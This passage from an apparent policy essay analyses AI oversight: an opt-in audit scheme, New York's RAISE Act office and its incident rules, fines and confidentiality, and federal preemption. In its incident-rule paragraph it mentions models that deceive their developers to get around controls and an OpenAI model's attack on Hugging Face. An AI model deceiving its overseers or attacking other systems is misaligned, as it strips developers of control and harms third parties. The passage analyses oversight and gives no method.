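The bigger difference is that Gujarat's plants had to be audited, while the Federation of American Scientists' fee scheme is opt-in. Careful developers would have the most reason to join, and those most in need of an audit could stay out. The draft act would fix this by making audits compulsory, but that would bring back the industry's opposition.

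The federation also argues that Supreme Court decisions such as *Trump v. Slaughter* will erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies, and that Congress should therefore have federal bodies supervise private auditors. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and a president who could dismiss its leaders could have them accredit friendly firms or stop assigning audits. Auditors would be most useful as a second line of oversight if insurers, large customers and state governments also relied on their reports, because federal officials could not then end the audits on their own.

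### New York's office

New York has gone furthest towards creating an overseer that no federal official controls. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT, an office within the state's financial regulator, will run it. In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, a deputy director who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened registration for developers on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, with a leader chosen and hiring under way, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

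The act, as amended in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains several of the six features. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and normally send the office a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models. These companies also pay proportional shares of the office's costs, and they cannot avoid the fee by choosing another regulator unless they keep their models out of New York. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Voters elect her separately, so a governor who lost interest in the law could not dismiss her.

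The incident rule is narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face might not have counted, because OpenAI could argue that it injured nobody and that any deception took place during a test. The act also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that reached similar capabilities with less computing would have no obligations to the office.

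Much of what the office learns will stay private. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and the yearly report, due from 2028, will give only anonymised totals. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but it also keeps the public from seeing which company keeps having accidents or whether the office responded. The office's own fines are small. New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* lets it charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for even the smallest company in the large group.

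The legislature also dropped the RAISE Act's independent audit requirement. The December 2025 version required large developers to hire an auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Under the version Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, they only have to explain in their frameworks how they use outside assessors. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law on the same subject (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which makes it easier for companies to comply with both.

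Other states could benefit from New York's reports without an office of their own. The act lets the office pass reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing so through a secure platform that financial regulators already share. If New York's office later lost its staff or the governor's support, officials elsewhere would still have the reports it had already shared.

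The main threat to the office comes from Washington. Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting laws would hold back American innovation. Differing state laws do raise companies' costs, although New York and California have reduced those costs by aligning their rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court victory or an act of Congress. If Congress replaced the state laws with national rules and left enforcement to one federal office, a single president could weaken the oversight of every American developer by the means that Hegseth used on the Pentagon's testers. If Congress also let state attorneys general enforce the national rules, companies would still have one set of rules, and no single official could stop the enforcement.
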